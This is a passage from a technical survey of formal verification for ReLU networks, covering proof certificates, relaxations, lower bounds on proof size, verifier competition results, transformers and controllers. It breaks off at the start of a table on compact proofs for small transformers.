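The small network with output −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a proof with two leaves, one for each case of the second unit. Let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs of the two units, and suppose the network's output is above 0, which would violate the property. If the second unit is active, the following inequalities hold.

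| Inequality | Why it holds | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| y₂ − y₁ > 0 | assumed violation | 1 |
| y₁ − 2x₁ ≥ 0 | a ReLU never outputs less than its weighted sum | 1 |
| x₁ − x₂ − y₂ ≥ 0 | the second unit is active, so both sides are equal | 1 |
| x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | the second unit is active | 1 |
| x₂ ≥ 0 | input box | 2 |

With these multipliers, every variable cancels and the sum is 0 > 0. If the second unit is inactive, then y₂ is 0, and adding y₂ − y₁ > 0, y₁ ≥ 0 and −y₂ ≥ 0 again gives 0 > 0.

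Marabou stores its certificates more compactly. It writes the network's weighted sums as equations and the other linear conditions as lower and upper bounds on single variables, so a certificate needs only one multiplier per equation. In an example from Isac and colleagues, the multipliers combine five equations into −2x₁ + 2x₂ − z₂ = 0, where x₁ is at least 2, x₂ is at most 1 and z₂ is at least 0. The checker substitutes the bound that makes each term largest and gets −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so the left side can never equal 0.

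Certificates for single leaves are short, so long proofs are long because they have many leaves. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves that contradictory inequalities in d variables always have a certificate with at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers. If the inequalities contain only rational numbers, the multipliers can be rational too, so a checker can avoid rounding errors.

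### What a verifier can prove without splitting

Most leaves still contain units that the verifier hasn't split. The verifier replaces each of these with a linear relaxation, a set of linear inequalities that allows everything the unit can really do and some things it can't. Suppose that a unit's weighted sum z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The standard relaxation of its output y is

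y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In a plot of y against z, these inequalities form a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU runs along the two lower edges. Gokavarapu shows that no smaller convex set contains both edges, so the triangle is the best linear relaxation for a verifier that knows only l and u.

For the small network, bounding the two terms separately gave an upper limit of 1 on the output. The triangle relaxation improves this to 2/3. It can't reach the true maximum of 0 because at x₁ = x₂ = 0 it allows the second unit to output 2/3, although the unit outputs 0 there. Splitting once on that unit removes the error.

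On larger networks, such errors add up. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that the relaxation-based verifiers they knew of all belong to one family, and none can prove more than an exact solution of the triangle relaxation. They spent more than 22 CPU-years computing these exact solutions for image classifiers. The results improved only slightly on existing verifiers, and a large gap remained between the robustness verifiers could prove and the perturbations attacks could find. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

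*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier with a tighter relaxation of single units, based on each unit's separate inputs instead of only their weighted sum. Its fast algorithm proved more than the strongest possible algorithm limited by the barrier. Splitting also gets past the barrier, but every split adds a leaf to the proof tree.

### A lower bound on the number of leaves

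For networks built from formulas, the lower bounds for tree-like resolution carry over to the number of leaves. The following argument is not from the literature, but a reader can check each step by hand.

Let F be an unsatisfiable 3-CNF formula with n variables and m clauses, each with three different variables. For each clause, the network in Soltanalian's reduction has three literal units and one overflow unit. Each literal unit computes ReLU(v − 1/2), where v is the value of one literal, and has output weight 2/3. The overflow unit computes ReLU(L − 1/3), where L is the average of the three literal values, and has output weight −1. Let τ be a threshold with (m − 1)/3 ≤ τ < m/3. The network's output g never exceeds (m − 1)/3, so the property g ≤ τ is true.

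Suppose the verifier splits only ReLUs, uses the triangle relaxation for all other undecided units, and derives the limits l and u only from the input box and the splits. We can write each clause of F as the inequality v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 1, or equivalently L ≥ 1/3. Consider any leaf that the verifier reaches by taking the active case whenever it splits an overflow unit.

1. Splitting a literal unit decides whether its variable x is at least or at most 1/2. Treat the first case as "x is true" and the second as "x is false".
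2. Take any inputs between 0 and 1 that satisfy all m clause inequalities, with x = 1 for every variable that the splits make true and x = 0 for every variable that they make false.
3. A literal unit on an undecided variable has a weighted sum between −1/2 and 1/2, so the triangle allows it to output v/2. On a decided variable, v is 0 or 1 and the unit's true output is 0 or 1/2, which is also v/2. The three literal units of a clause can therefore add (2/3) · (v₁ + v₂ + v₃)/2 = L to the network's output.
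4. Since L is at least 1/3, the true output of the overflow unit is L − 1/3, and the relaxation always allows the true output. The clause as a whole adds L − (L − 1/3) = 1/3.
5. The relaxed output of the network is then m/3, which is above τ. The inequalities at this leaf thus have a common solution, and no Farkas certificate exists.

So a leaf of this kind can have a certificate only if no inputs fit the description in step 2. In that case, a simple procedure called unit propagation also finds a contradiction. When all but one of a clause's literals are false, unit propagation makes the last one true. It repeats this until some clause has only false literals, which is a contradiction, or until the rule no longer applies. If it stops without a contradiction, every clause has a true literal or at least two undecided ones. Setting all undecided variables to 1/2 then satisfies every clause inequality,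 because 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so by step 5 the leaf has no certificate.

This lets us turn the verifier's tree into a search tree for F. Wherever the verifier split an overflow unit, keep only the active branch. Then replace each leaf with the steps of unit propagation, written as branchings. One side of each branching breaks a clause immediately, and the other side continues. There are at most n such steps, so each leaf becomes at most n + 1 leaves. A binary tree with k leaves has 2k − 1 nodes, and the search tree is a tree-like resolution refutation with at most one clause per node. If S is the size of the smallest tree-like refutation of F, then

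number of leaves ≥ S / (2(n + 1)).

By Chvátal and Szemerédi's theorem, S is at least 2^(κn) for almost all random 3-CNF formulas of a fixed density above the threshold. The number of units in the network is proportional to n, so the size of the proof tree is exponential in the size of the network. No rule for choosing splits, including a learned one, can avoid this.

The bound is close to the best possible. Once the splits make all three literals of a clause false, that clause adds at most 0 to the relaxed output and every other clause adds at most 1/3. The total is at most (m − 1)/3, which proves the property in this case. Any search tree for F therefore gives a verifier's proof with the same number of leaves.

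The formula with all eight clauses on three variables illustrates both bounds, again with 5/2 as the threshold. The relaxed maximum is 8/3 before any split and remains 8/3 after one variable is decided. Unit propagation can't begin until two variables are decided, so every leaf is at least two splits deep and the tree has at least four leaves. Four leaves are enough, because the second split lowers the relaxed maximum to the true maximum of 7/3.

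The bound can be exponential even when a person could easily prove the property. For Tseitin formulas, adding up the parity equations proves it, but on well-connected graphs the number of leaves grows exponentially with the size of the graph. A graph with 100 nodes and three edges per node gives a network with 150 inputs and 1,600 ReLUs.

The argument applies to networks with one hidden layer that encode a formula in this way, and it doesn't predict the size of proofs for trained networks. Tighter relaxations of single units wouldn't shorten these proofs, because each literal unit has only one input, which makes the triangle already optimal for it, and the overflow units already have their true outputs. Relaxing the four units of a clause together wouldn't help either, because any values with v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 1 are an average of true/false assignments that satisfy the clause, and the clause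 adds 1/3 at each of those assignments.

A verifier might need fewer leaves if it relaxed units from different clauses together. It might also need fewer if it used the assumed violation to tighten the limits on the inputs and units, as Marabou can.

### Verifiers that learn from conflicts

A pure branch-and-bound verifier does not record why it ruled out a case. Some newer verifiers borrow a method from satisfiability solvers and record the reason as a clause about which units are active. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) reported in *DeepCDCL* that this method significantly sped up verification of aircraft collision avoidance networks and networks that recognize handwritten digits.

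*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) derives the learned clauses from Farkas certificates. When Marabou finds a contradiction, the program checks which bounds the certificate used and traces them back to the splits they came from. It leaves out splits that played no part, so the clause is shorter and rules out more cases.

For example, suppose a verifier splits the first unit of the small network, starts with its active case, and then splits the second unit. When both units are active, the certificate in the table above applies. The certificate doesn't use the fact that the first unit is active, so the verifier learns "the second unit is inactive" as a condition for any violation. When the second unit is inactive, the verifier learns "the second unit is active" in the same way. Resolving these two clauses gives the empty clause, so the verifier can stop without examining the inactive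 case of the first unit.

Because the verifier can reuse a learned clause anywhere in the search, its proof is no longer tree-like, and the lower bounds for general resolution apply instead. On the networks built from formulas, the argument above still works for each learned clause. The splits that the clause rules out lead to a contradiction by unit propagation, so resolution can derive the corresponding clause from F in at most n steps. For the overflow units, we again consider only the active case. If the verifier's proof has N learned clauses and resolution steps, F has a general resolution refutation with at most about n · N steps.

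Chvátal and Szemerédi's theorem holds for general resolution too, so even with clause learning, proofs grow exponentially for almost all networks built from random 3-CNF formulas. Clause learning can still save an exponential amount of work on formulas whose general refutations are much shorter than their tree-like ones.

Learned clauses can also be reused for other properties. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, a clause remains valid for the same network if the new property's inputs and forbidden outputs are subsets of the earlier property's. This happens when someone looks for the largest robust region around an image by testing smaller and smaller regions. Reusing clauses made such series of checks up to 1.9 times as fast.

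### Verifiers that add cutting planes

A verifier can also add facts it derives during the search to its linear inequalities. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, give each undecided unit i a variable aᵢ that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive. The relaxation allows any value from 0 to 1. If the verifier finds that units 1 and 3 can't both be inactive in a violation, it adds the inequality a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1. This inequality can tighten the bound in other branches even before the verifier splits either unit there. Zhou and colleagues also try to remove units from each inequality, because shorter inequalities exclude more.

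These inequalities are clauses in another notation, and the resolution bounds still apply to the networks built from formulas. At the point used in the argument above, the variable for an undecided literal unit equals the literal's value, 1/2. Any learned clause with two undecided literals is therefore already satisfied, so the new inequality doesn't exclude the point. Only clauses that trigger unit propagation help, as in a verifier that learns clauses without adding them to the relaxation.

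General cutting planes are more powerful. An earlier method took them from an integer programming solver, which can combine inequalities and round the result. Rounding gives the pigeonhole formula a short refutation, so the bounds for resolution no longer apply. The relevant lower bounds are for cutting planes and Stabbing Planes, and they concern other formulas, such as those about cliques in random graphs. They also assume that the inequalities contain only the formula's own variables. A verifier's cuts can also contain the outputs of units, so applying these bounds to networks would take a further argument.

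Zhou and colleagues found that the integer programming solver often runs out of time on large networks before it returns any cuts. Their method derives cuts from cases that the verifier has already closed, so it can still produce them for these networks.

### How large the proofs are

Proofs for trained networks are much smaller than the worst case. In 2022, Isac and colleagues tested their method on 45 collision avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Marabou proved 113 safety properties, and the proofs had about 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per property. Each network has 2^300 conceivable cases. Writing the proofs added an average of 5.7% to the running time, and checking them usually took less time than finding them.

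The checker rejected 77 of the leaves, probably because of rounding errors. A slower solver with exact arithmetic then proved all 77 in under 20 seconds each, so the networks were safe and only the certificates were wrong.

Besides its leaves, such a proof contains lemmas, which are tighter bounds that Marabou derives during its search. For example, a lemma might state that a unit's weighted sum is at most 5 because its output is at most 5. Each lemma needs its own list of multipliers, but many lemmas are unnecessary. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that removes these by working backward from a leaf to find the lemmas that its certificate used.

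The program then checks whether the certificate would still work without some of these lemmas. In one of the paper's examples, a combination that would have to equal 0 is at most −2, which is a contradiction. Without one lemma the limit rises to −1, which is still below 0, so the program drops that lemma. The table shows average results for properties that hold. It counts every list of multipliers, for both leaves and lemmas.

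| Networks | ReLUs per network | Lists before | Lists after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| Text classification | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 65–198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s |
| Collision avoidance | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 7.8 s |
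| Handwritten digits | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |

The number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of proof length. The digit networks have almost six times as many ReLUs as the collision avoidance networks but needed about a sixth as many lists. These averages exclude the hardest cases because they cover only properties that every version of the program could settle.

Before minimization, 57 of 180 collision avoidance problems exhausted 16 gigabytes of memory. When the program discarded unused lemmas as it ran, none did, and the number of completed safety proofs rose from 82 to 107. The other 29 problems reached the five-hour time limit instead. Removing lemmas doesn't change the tree, so it can't help when the tree has too many leaves.

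PICID writes its proofs in a standard format that an independent checker can read, and more than 99% of them passed the check. In one case, the verifier wrongly reported that a network was safe, and the proof showed which steps might have caused the error. The proofs don't cover the simplifications that Marabou makes before its search begins, so a mistake there could go unnoticed.

Another way to shorten a proof is to verify a smaller network. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose proofs in two parts. One part shows that a simplified network is safe, and the other shows that its possible outputs include all those of the original network.

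Elboher and colleagues' method simplifies a network by removing units with similar output ranges and adding an interval to the next layer that covers their combined effect. In their example, three units have outputs in [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and weights of 1, 1 and −5, so the interval from −0.55 to −0.45 replaces them. Because the interval makes the simplified network less precise, the verifier may find a violation that the original network doesn't have. The method must then restore some detail and try again. They expect much shorter proofs from this method but have not yet measured any.

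## How far verification scales in practice

Since 2020, an annual competition called VNN-COMP has tested verifiers on a shared set of networks and properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from July 2026. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. It runs branch and bound on a GPU and adds cutting planes that it infers during the search. Second place went to Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

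The organizers run every tool on rented servers of equal cost. The top eight tools of 2026 all used a machine with 32 virtual processor cores, 128 gigabytes of memory and one GPU. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 properties and a total limit of 132 hours, an average of about 2 minutes and 20 seconds per property. A timeout therefore usually means a tool ran for a few minutes on one GPU.

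A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and a timeout scores zero. The 2026 competition included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample and then bounds the output once without splitting. It finished ninth of 13, ahead of some tools that do split, partly because it attempted every benchmark.

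*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 properties (95%) in the main track, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples to 1,082. NeuralSAT, which learns clauses from conflicts, came second with 2,437, and PyRAT third with 2,092. But 1,080 of the properties concern two tiny text classifiers, so the 95% figure is weak evidence of how well verification works on larger networks.

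Some of the reported proofs were wrong. One benchmark contains 50 properties, all false, with well-hidden counterexamples. CORA reported 18 of them as true, and NeuralSAT reported 12. On image classifiers for the CIFAR-100 dataset, NNV reported 190 of 200 properties as true, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of them. On large networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues say that a long-term goal is to require tools to supply checkable proofs.

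Even a correct proof may not apply to the network that people run. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers assume exact real numbers, while computers round. For an input very close to the limit, the network may violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another.

### Network size and difficulty

The table shows how many properties α,β-CROWN settled in nine of the 2025 benchmarks, ordered by the size of the largest network.

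| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | a drone controller is stable | 80 of 80 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | all points in a box get the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | collision avoidance advice meets a given condition | 186 of 186 |
| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | small image changes keep the label | 125 of 200 |
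| CORA | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | small image changes keep the label | 153 of 180 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | small image changes keep the label | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | small image changes keep the label | 129 of 200 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 17,000–67 million | 2 | the output stays on one side of a threshold | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | small image changes keep the label | 18 of 18 |

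A network's number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every property on VGG16 but could not settle 75 properties on the ViT networks, which are about 2,000 times smaller. The number of inputs doesn't explain this either, since VGG16 has the most.

The difficulty of verification depends more on how much the property lets the input vary than on the network's size. Some of the VGG16 properties let only a single pixel change, so most units can't switch between active and inactive. The TLL networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input square into small pieces and bound the output on each.

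The shares also depend on how the proposers chose the properties and time limits. For ViT, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed every property that a simple bound could prove and allowed 100 seconds for each of the rest, compared with an average of 20 minutes for VGG16. The table still shows that large networks can have provable properties and that the best tool can fail on small ones, but these differences mean we can't use it to rank architectures.

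### What the proofs cover

Most of the image properties apply to a single image. In the ViT benchmark, each image needs its own proof that its label stays the same if no color value changes by more than 1/255, about one brightness level on a screen.

Other properties cover every state a system can be in, but the networks checked for them are much smaller. The cersyve benchmark tests whether a safety certificate for a controller is valid everywhere in a bounded state space. Its networks have two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 cases and refuted the other six.

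The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to the behavior of a chatbot. One of its two classifiers should recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other should recognize medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a network with 128 hidden units then classifies. For each sentence, the proposers generated variants with typos, changed words and new phrasings, and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The property to verify is that the network gives the right label everywhere in the box.

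α,β-CROWN proved 433 of these properties and found counterexamples to the other 647. A proof covers the small classifier but not the language model in front of it. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

A claim such as "this model never helps an attacker" is much further from being verified. Nobody has a mathematical definition of helping an attacker, and whether advice helps depends on facts outside the network, so a verifier can't start until somebody replaces the claim with an exact one. The claim would also have to cover every possible conversation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 pieces, and they don't form a small box around one example.

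### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks of the same size because their attention layers multiply values that both depend on the input, and they use smooth functions such as the exponential. A verifier can split a ReLU into two exactly linear cases, but for a smooth function it has to divide the input range into intervals and use approximate linear bounds in each. Using more intervals reduces the error but doesn't necessarily remove it.

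The two ViT networks are image classifiers simplified for verification. They have two and three layers, with three attention heads each, and replace the usual layer normalization with an operation that is easier to verify. One network divides each image into 4 patches and the other into 16, whereas a language model may apply attention to thousands of word pieces. Both networks label about 60% of unmodified images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 robustness properties, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67.

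Another benchmark uses networks that generate pictures of a car at a given distance, and some of these networks also contain transformer layers. Three tools settled all 21 properties in that benchmark, but its networks have only five inputs, each limited to a small range.

None of the 25 benchmarks scored in 2025 involved a model that generates text. Leading AI companies mostly keep the sizes of their current models secret, but OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 had about a trillion in 2025. A trillion parameters is over 7,000 times as many as VGG16 has and 13 million times as many as the larger ViT network has. Since parameter count predicts difficulty poorly, these ratios alone don't show that verification is impossible. But a language model also feeds each word piece it produces back into its input, so proving a property of a whole answer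 requires reasoning about a loop.

### Controllers in a closed loop

Researchers have verified feedback loops in which a small neural network controls a machine. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four tools attempted 12 such verification tasks. In each task, the network observes the machine's state and chooses an action, and equations describe how the machine moves.

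In the cruise control task, a car follows another car that suddenly brakes. A network with five layers of 20 units controls the following car, acting every 0.1 seconds. The tools must prove that the distance between the cars stays above 10 + 1.4v for the next 5 seconds, where v is the following car's speed. The proof must cover all starting positions and speeds within small ranges, such as speeds between 30 and 30.2. All four tools succeeded in under four seconds.

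At each time step, the tools compute a set that contains every state the machine could be in. Each step adds some error that enlarges the set, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. The set can therefore grow out of control even when the machine is stable. This happened to CORA on a spacecraft docking task.

A tool can reduce the error by dividing the starting set into smaller boxes and following each one separately. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 boxes to show that a quadrotor reaches the right altitude. The computation grows quickly, since halving every side of a six-dimensional box gives 64 boxes and halving again gives 4,096.

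| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, standard training | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Quadrotor reaches its altitude | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |

The two robot controllers have the same architecture, but CORA needed about 180 times as long for the one with standard training. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking each range of starting values to a hundredth of its width.

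No tool solved the docking task, where the speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. In another task, a cart has to balance a pole and keep it almost perfectly still from the eighth to the tenth second. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the proof has to follow 500 steps. CORA was the only tool that succeeded, but just for starting ranges 40% as wide as required.

All the controllers have at most a thousand units and five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues reused the 2025 tasks, and the tools settled essentially the same ones as in 2025.

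These proofs also depend on the model of the machine. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, and under this assumption it found a violation in a pendulum task that the other three tools had verified.

### What a timeout means

When a tool times out, the property may be false, with a counterexample that the tool missed. If the property is true, the tool's proof system may have no short proof of it, the tool may have failed to find a short proof that exists, or its code may be too slow to finish a proof of manageable size. The competitions record only the timeout, so we can't tell from their results how often each of these is the cause.

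Of the possible obstacles to scaling, slow code is the easiest to test for. Between 2025 and 2026, JuliaReach's developers rewrote some of its libraries, and the time for one pendulum proof fell from 40 minutes to 14 on the same hardware. Vibecheck's second place suggests that AI tools can make fast implementations much easier to produce.

One could check whether speed is the problem by rerunning the unsolved properties with 10 and 100 times as much time, and recording how many cases the tool closes per second and how many remain open. A tree with 10 million leaves takes almost three hours at 1,000 leaves per second, and under two minutes if the code becomes 100 times faster. But if every additional undecided unit doubles the tree, code that is 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more units in the same time.

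A change in how a verifier searches can reveal short proofs that it had missed. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, changed how verifiers choose which unit to split. In Marabou, their method works as follows near the top of the search tree:

1. Pick ten undecided units as candidates.
2. For each candidate, try both the active and the inactive case, and one further split below each.
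3. Count how many other units each case decides. If two cases decide a and b units, their combined score is ab/(a + b + 1).
4. Split on the candidate with the best score.

Balanced splits score higher. Deciding five units in each case scores 2.3, while deciding nine in one case and one in the other scores 0.8.

On 235 difficult properties, this method raised the number that Marabou settled from 30 to 47. Marabou still settled 47 without using the tighter bounds that the method also produces, so the gain came from the better splits. Any of the additional properties that are true must have had short enough proofs all along. On one network from a database system, the running time fell from 538 seconds to 66.

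Adding the method to α,β-CROWN, whose usual rule already looks one split ahead, raised the number of settled properties from 617 to 619 out of 1,072. It also made the tool faster, but 453 properties remained open. Either these properties have no small trees, or looking two splits ahead is not enough to find such trees.

Showing that no short proof exists is harder, because it requires a lower bound on proof length. One VNN-COMP benchmark encodes random 3-CNF formulas as neural networks, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable. In 2025, three tools proved safety for all 50 unsatisfiable formulas, while PyRAT and nnenum proved it for only nine each. The three tools' results show that manageable proofs exist in their own proof systems, but the methods used by PyRAT and nnenum may require much longer ones.

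These results don't conflict with the exponential lower bounds, because the formulas have at most 100 variables. At that size, even a bound of 2^(n/10) would require only about 1,000 clauses.

Larger formulas with known proof lengths would make a better test. If a verifier that only branches times out on a network built from a large Tseitin formula on a well-connected graph, the reason is that no short branching proof exists. Pebbling formulas, which can have short proofs in general resolution but only long ones in tree-like resolution, could show whether a verifier that learns clauses benefits from reusing them. One could then compare how running times grow on these networks and on trained ones.

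The ReluSplitter benchmark allows a similar test on trained networks. It rewrites a network to have more undecided units while computing the same function. If a verifier settles a property of the original network but times out on the rewritten one, the property still has a manageable proof for the rewritten network, which combines a proof that the two networks agree with the proof for the original. The timeout must therefore come from the verifier's rules or its search.

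In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 171 of the 220 properties in this benchmark, while nnenum settled only 24, although it had settled all 186 ACAS Xu properties. But the benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks from several sources, so these totals don't isolate the effect of rewriting. Comparing each rewritten network with its original would isolate that effect.

One can also try to measure a lower bound directly for a single trained network. If no combination of two splits closes a case, every leaf is at least three splits deep, so the tree has at least eight leaves. With 300 undecided units, checking this takes about 180,000 bound computations. Ruling out all combinations of up to five splits takes more than 600 billion computations and proves only that the tree has at least 64 leaves.

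## Networks built or analyzed so that short proofs exist

Lower bounds on proof length apply to the hardest networks of a given kind, so a developer who needs a guarantee can try to avoid those networks. The developer can choose an architecture that is easy to verify, train the network so that simple bounds are tight, work out how the trained network computes its answers, or design the whole system so that its safety depends on one simple condition.

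### Few inputs and one hidden layer

When a verifier solves a linear program for each region on which a network is linear, proof length depends mainly on the number of regions. With one hidden layer, the boundaries between regions are hyperplanes, one for each unit. A hyperplane is a line if the network has two inputs and a plane if it has three.

Three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, although three units have eight combinations of active and inactive. To count regions in general, suppose that m − 1 hyperplanes are in place in d dimensions and we add one more. The old hyperplanes cut the new one into pieces, and each piece divides one old region in two. The new hyperplane itself has only d − 1 dimensions. If R(m, d) is the largest possible number of regions, then

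R(m, d) = R(m − 1, d) + R(m − 1, d − 1).

The solution is the number of ways to choose at most d of the m hyperplanes, which is O(m^d) when d is fixed. Soltanalian's network with 32 units and three inputs therefore has at most 1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960 = 5,489 regions, compared with over four billion combinations of active and inactive units.

A verifier still has to find these regions among all the combinations. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) use a known algorithm to list the regions efficiently, then solve linear programs in each. For a fixed number of inputs, the running time is polynomial in the number of units.

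They proved the same for two-level lattice (TLL) networks, which take the smallest value in each of several groups of linear functions and output the largest of these. Such a network is linear wherever the order of its linear functions stays the same, so one hyperplane for each pair of functions is enough to divide the input space into regions where the network is linear. With 64 functions and two inputs, these hyperplanes are 2,016 lines, which create at most about two million regions. VNN-COMP includes TLL networks.

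Counting regions helps only when the number of inputs is small. If a layer of 100 units has 100 or more inputs, all 2^100 combinations can occur, and a network that takes even a small image has hundreds of inputs.

Adding layers also removes the guarantee. A unit in the second layer receives values that bend wherever a first-layer unit switches, so its boundary can also bend and cut through many more regions. For example, 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding this output into a second copy of the same two units gives two peaks, and each further copy doubles the number of peaks. Twenty copies use 40 units and produce over a million linear pieces, whereas a single layer of 40 units with one input produces at most 41.

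Without a limit on depth, verification is NP-complete even for narrow networks with one input. A deep network can be rewritten as a TLL network, which is easy to verify relative to its size, but Ferlez and Shoukry point out that the TLL version may need exponentially more units than the original.

### Training a network for tight bounds

Interval bound propagation bounds a network's output with less computation than most other methods. It gives each input and each unit a lower and an upper limit, working forward one layer at a time. For a weighted sum, the midpoint of the new interval is the weighted sum of the old midpoints. The new half-width is the sum of the old half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight.

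The small network from before outputs −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ lies between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1.

1. The first unit's sum, 2x₁, has midpoint 0 and half-width 2, so it lies between −2 and 2. After the ReLU, the limits are 0 and 2.
2. The second unit's sum, x₁ − x₂, has midpoint −0.5 and half-width 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so it lies between −2 and 1. After the ReLU, the limits are 0 and 1.
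3. The output has midpoint −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and half-width 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so it lies between −2 and 1.

The true range is −2 to 0. The proof consists of two numbers per unit, and computing them takes about as much work as running the network twice.

Step 3 lets the first unit take its lowest value while the second takes its highest, although no input causes both. Such errors grow quickly with depth. Suppose each unit has 1,000 inputs with weights of about 0.03 and random signs. The actual values then stay roughly the same size from layer to layer, but each weighted sum widens the intervals by a factor of about 32. Even if every ReLU halves the width, ten layers widen the intervals by a factor of about 10^12.

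Certified training prevents this by including the bounds in the training objective. While ordinary training reduces the network's error on each example, certified training reduces the largest error that the bounds allow anywhere in a box around the example. This favors units that stay either active or inactive throughout the box, and weights whose worst cases don't accumulate.

The small network shows why certified training can reduce accuracy. Let v be the second unit's weight in the output, currently 1. The interval method bounds the output above by v, so lowering v to 0.25 lowers the bound to 0.25. But lowering v also changes the output at the input (1, 0) from −1 to −1.75. If −1 was the right answer, the network is now easier to verify but less accurate. A larger network has more ways to be both easy to verify and accurate, but certified training still usually lowers accuracy on ordinary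 inputs.

Training can greatly affect verification, as it did for the two robot controllers with the same architecture. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a related method on a sparse autoencoder added to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The autoencoder is a network that translates the model's internal values into a short list of active features that people can label, then reconstructs the values from that list. A safety auditor who reads the features needs to know that the reconstruction is accurate.

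Ladner and Althoff bounded an autoencoder's largest reconstruction error over sets meant to cover versions of a sentence with some words replaced by synonyms. They then retrained an existing autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. The certified bound fell by about 90%, and the retrained autoencoder used 81% fewer features at a time, an average of 13.9.

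This guarantee covers one layer. Verifiers can't yet track a set of inputs through a complete language model, so Ladner and Althoff built the set for each layer from the internal values of sample sentences. Only two or three of the 20 strongest features for a sentence provably survived the changes. A better autoencoder can't correct all of this instability, because some of it comes from GPT-2 itself. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word piece in 21% of cases.

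Interval bounds take little compute, even for very large networks. No one knows whether a large language model can be trained to have tight bounds and still be useful.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

A verifier normally knows a network's weights but not how they produce its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowing this leads to shorter proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

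The models solve the task in two steps. The attention head first gives more weight to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4, so a 40 gets over 200,000 times as much weight as a 30. The head then copies whatever it attends to. Other parts of the model, such as those that depend on the order of the numbers, have little effect.

Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on accuracy, which are weaker guarantees than safety properties because they allow some wrong answers. Each proof has a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates a model's accuracy, followed by the record of that calculation for one model. The record is much longer than the argument, so they measured proof length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

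| What the calculation checks | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
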